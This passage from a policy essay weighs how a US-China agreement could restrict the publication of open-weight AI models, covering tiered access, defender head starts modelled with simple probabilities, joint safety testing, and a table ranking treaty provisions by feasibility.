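Poorer countries have the most understandable objection. CFG reports a surge of contributors to AI projects from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which GitHub partly attributes to the availability of open tools. A country that relied on a foreign company's closed model could lose it in a political dispute, and the Scher draft suggests cutting off access to pressure non-members. A ban would leave existing public models available, however, and the models most likely to fail a safety test are also the largest and hardest to run. Few of these countries could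 run Kimi K3 for many users today. They would lose more as hardware became cheaper, so a ban should come with a promise of access that members couldn't withdraw over an unrelated dispute.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a more practical objection, that restrictions push risky models into places where governments see less of them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines a related problem with a mathematical model. Well-funded attackers may steal a withheld model or find a substitute, while the people defending ordinary computer systems have to wait. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's starting values, which are assumptions and not measurements, are 0.95 for well-funded attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year:

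- attackers still lack a substitute with probability e^(−0.95) ≈ 39%
- defenders still lack one with probability e^(−0.70) ≈ 50%

Publishing the model at the start would therefore give more new access to defenders than to well-funded attackers. But it would give the most new access to casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because that depends on how much harm each group would do and on the downside of never being able to recall the weights.

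The objection is strongest against a country that acts alone, because attackers can then use a foreign model. An agreement binding every major developer would remove many of those substitutes. Both groups would wait longer, and withholding a model would delay serious attackers more than it does now.

### Tiered release

CFG proposes tiers of access between fully open and fully closed. Most models would stay open. Approved researchers could download riskier ones, as they already can with sensitive medical data from collections like the UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", where they use a model without receiving its weights. CFG admits that someone would have to pay to run this system, and that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

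Tiered access answers the research objection fairly well, but every approved download creates another copy to guard. Licence terms give little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Under a compute cap, sandboxes are therefore safer than approved downloads for the most capable models. Researchers who need direct access to the weights could study them on computers that inspectors control.

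A developer can also give defenders a model before everyone else. In Commey's model, this helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and have a head start of τ years, the probability of success is:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and λ is still 0.95, a six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time. A two-week head start, the length of Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3, succeeds about 7% of the time. Short delays are useful for testing a model, but they give most organisations far too little time to repair their systems.

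### Joint testing by the United States and China

Tiers and publication bans both need tests that the two governments accept. To test a rival's closed model, a government must confirm that it has been given the right model and protect both that model and its own test questions. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough for this. Public models avoid these problems, which is why Loke and Casper suggest starting with them.

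Tests before publication need more trust because the weights are still secret. But a developer that plans to publish the weights in two weeks loses little by showing the model to inspectors now. Each government could test its own country's models first and let the other repeat the tests at the developer's site. They would probably test for cyberattack capabilities first, since neither would want to give the other its best test questions about biological weapons.

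The United States and China both have some of the necessary testing experience. Americans have tested Chinese models and, according to The Wire China, a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In July 2026 both countries joined 19 other Asia-Pacific economies in backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). This wording doesn't require any particular test, but a negotiator could cite it when asking for one.

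The work could take place within the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to at the September summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they plan another exchange by November. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and the accusations of AI theft.

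Loke and Casper warn that either government could misuse safety standards for its own advantage. For example, American testers could fail Chinese models to protect American companies, or Chinese testers could pass a dangerous model to boost exports. Publishing the test methods and letting a third country repeat the tests would make this harder. But developers could then train models to pass the published tests, so the testers would need to keep some questions secret.

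### Ranking the provisions

The table ranks the provisions by how much of the open-weight problem each would address. The last two columns are judgements based on what each government had said and done by December 2026.

| Provision | What it would achieve | Acceptable to the United States? | Acceptable to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban based on tests | Most: keeps stronger models from becoming public | Unlikely without a change of policy and a legal fight | Possible if the rules are equal and chip controls ease |
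| Standstill during talks | Much, if a ban follows | Possible as a voluntary promise | Only for a short time and in return for something |
| Pressure on non-members | Little at first, more later | Likely | Doubtful, since China courts many of these countries |
| Counting new compute since the cut-off date | Some: stops known companies from splitting runs | Likely, if it accepts a cap | Likely, if it accepts a cap |
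| Inference limits | Some: restrains large users only | Unlikely | Possible, if limits per owner are equal |
| Joint testing | Little alone, but a ban needs it | Likely | Likely |
| Hosting duties | Little: hinders casual users | Possible, with objections over speech | Likely |

The table omits the option of counting the original training run because that would ban nearly all adaptation of large public models and still miss people who trained them in secret.

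The most useful provisions are among the hardest to agree on, so it makes sense to start with those further down the table. Joint testing requires little of either government and would establish the pass mark that a publication ban needs. A standstill should come next, as soon as both sides are serious about a cap, because anything published before it begins can't be recovered. Rules on new compute can follow with the treaty. If the two governments could agree on only one binding rule about open weights, it should be a ban on publishing models that fail the tests, because everyone could see a violation and enforcement wouldn't depend on finding small, hidden stocks of chips.
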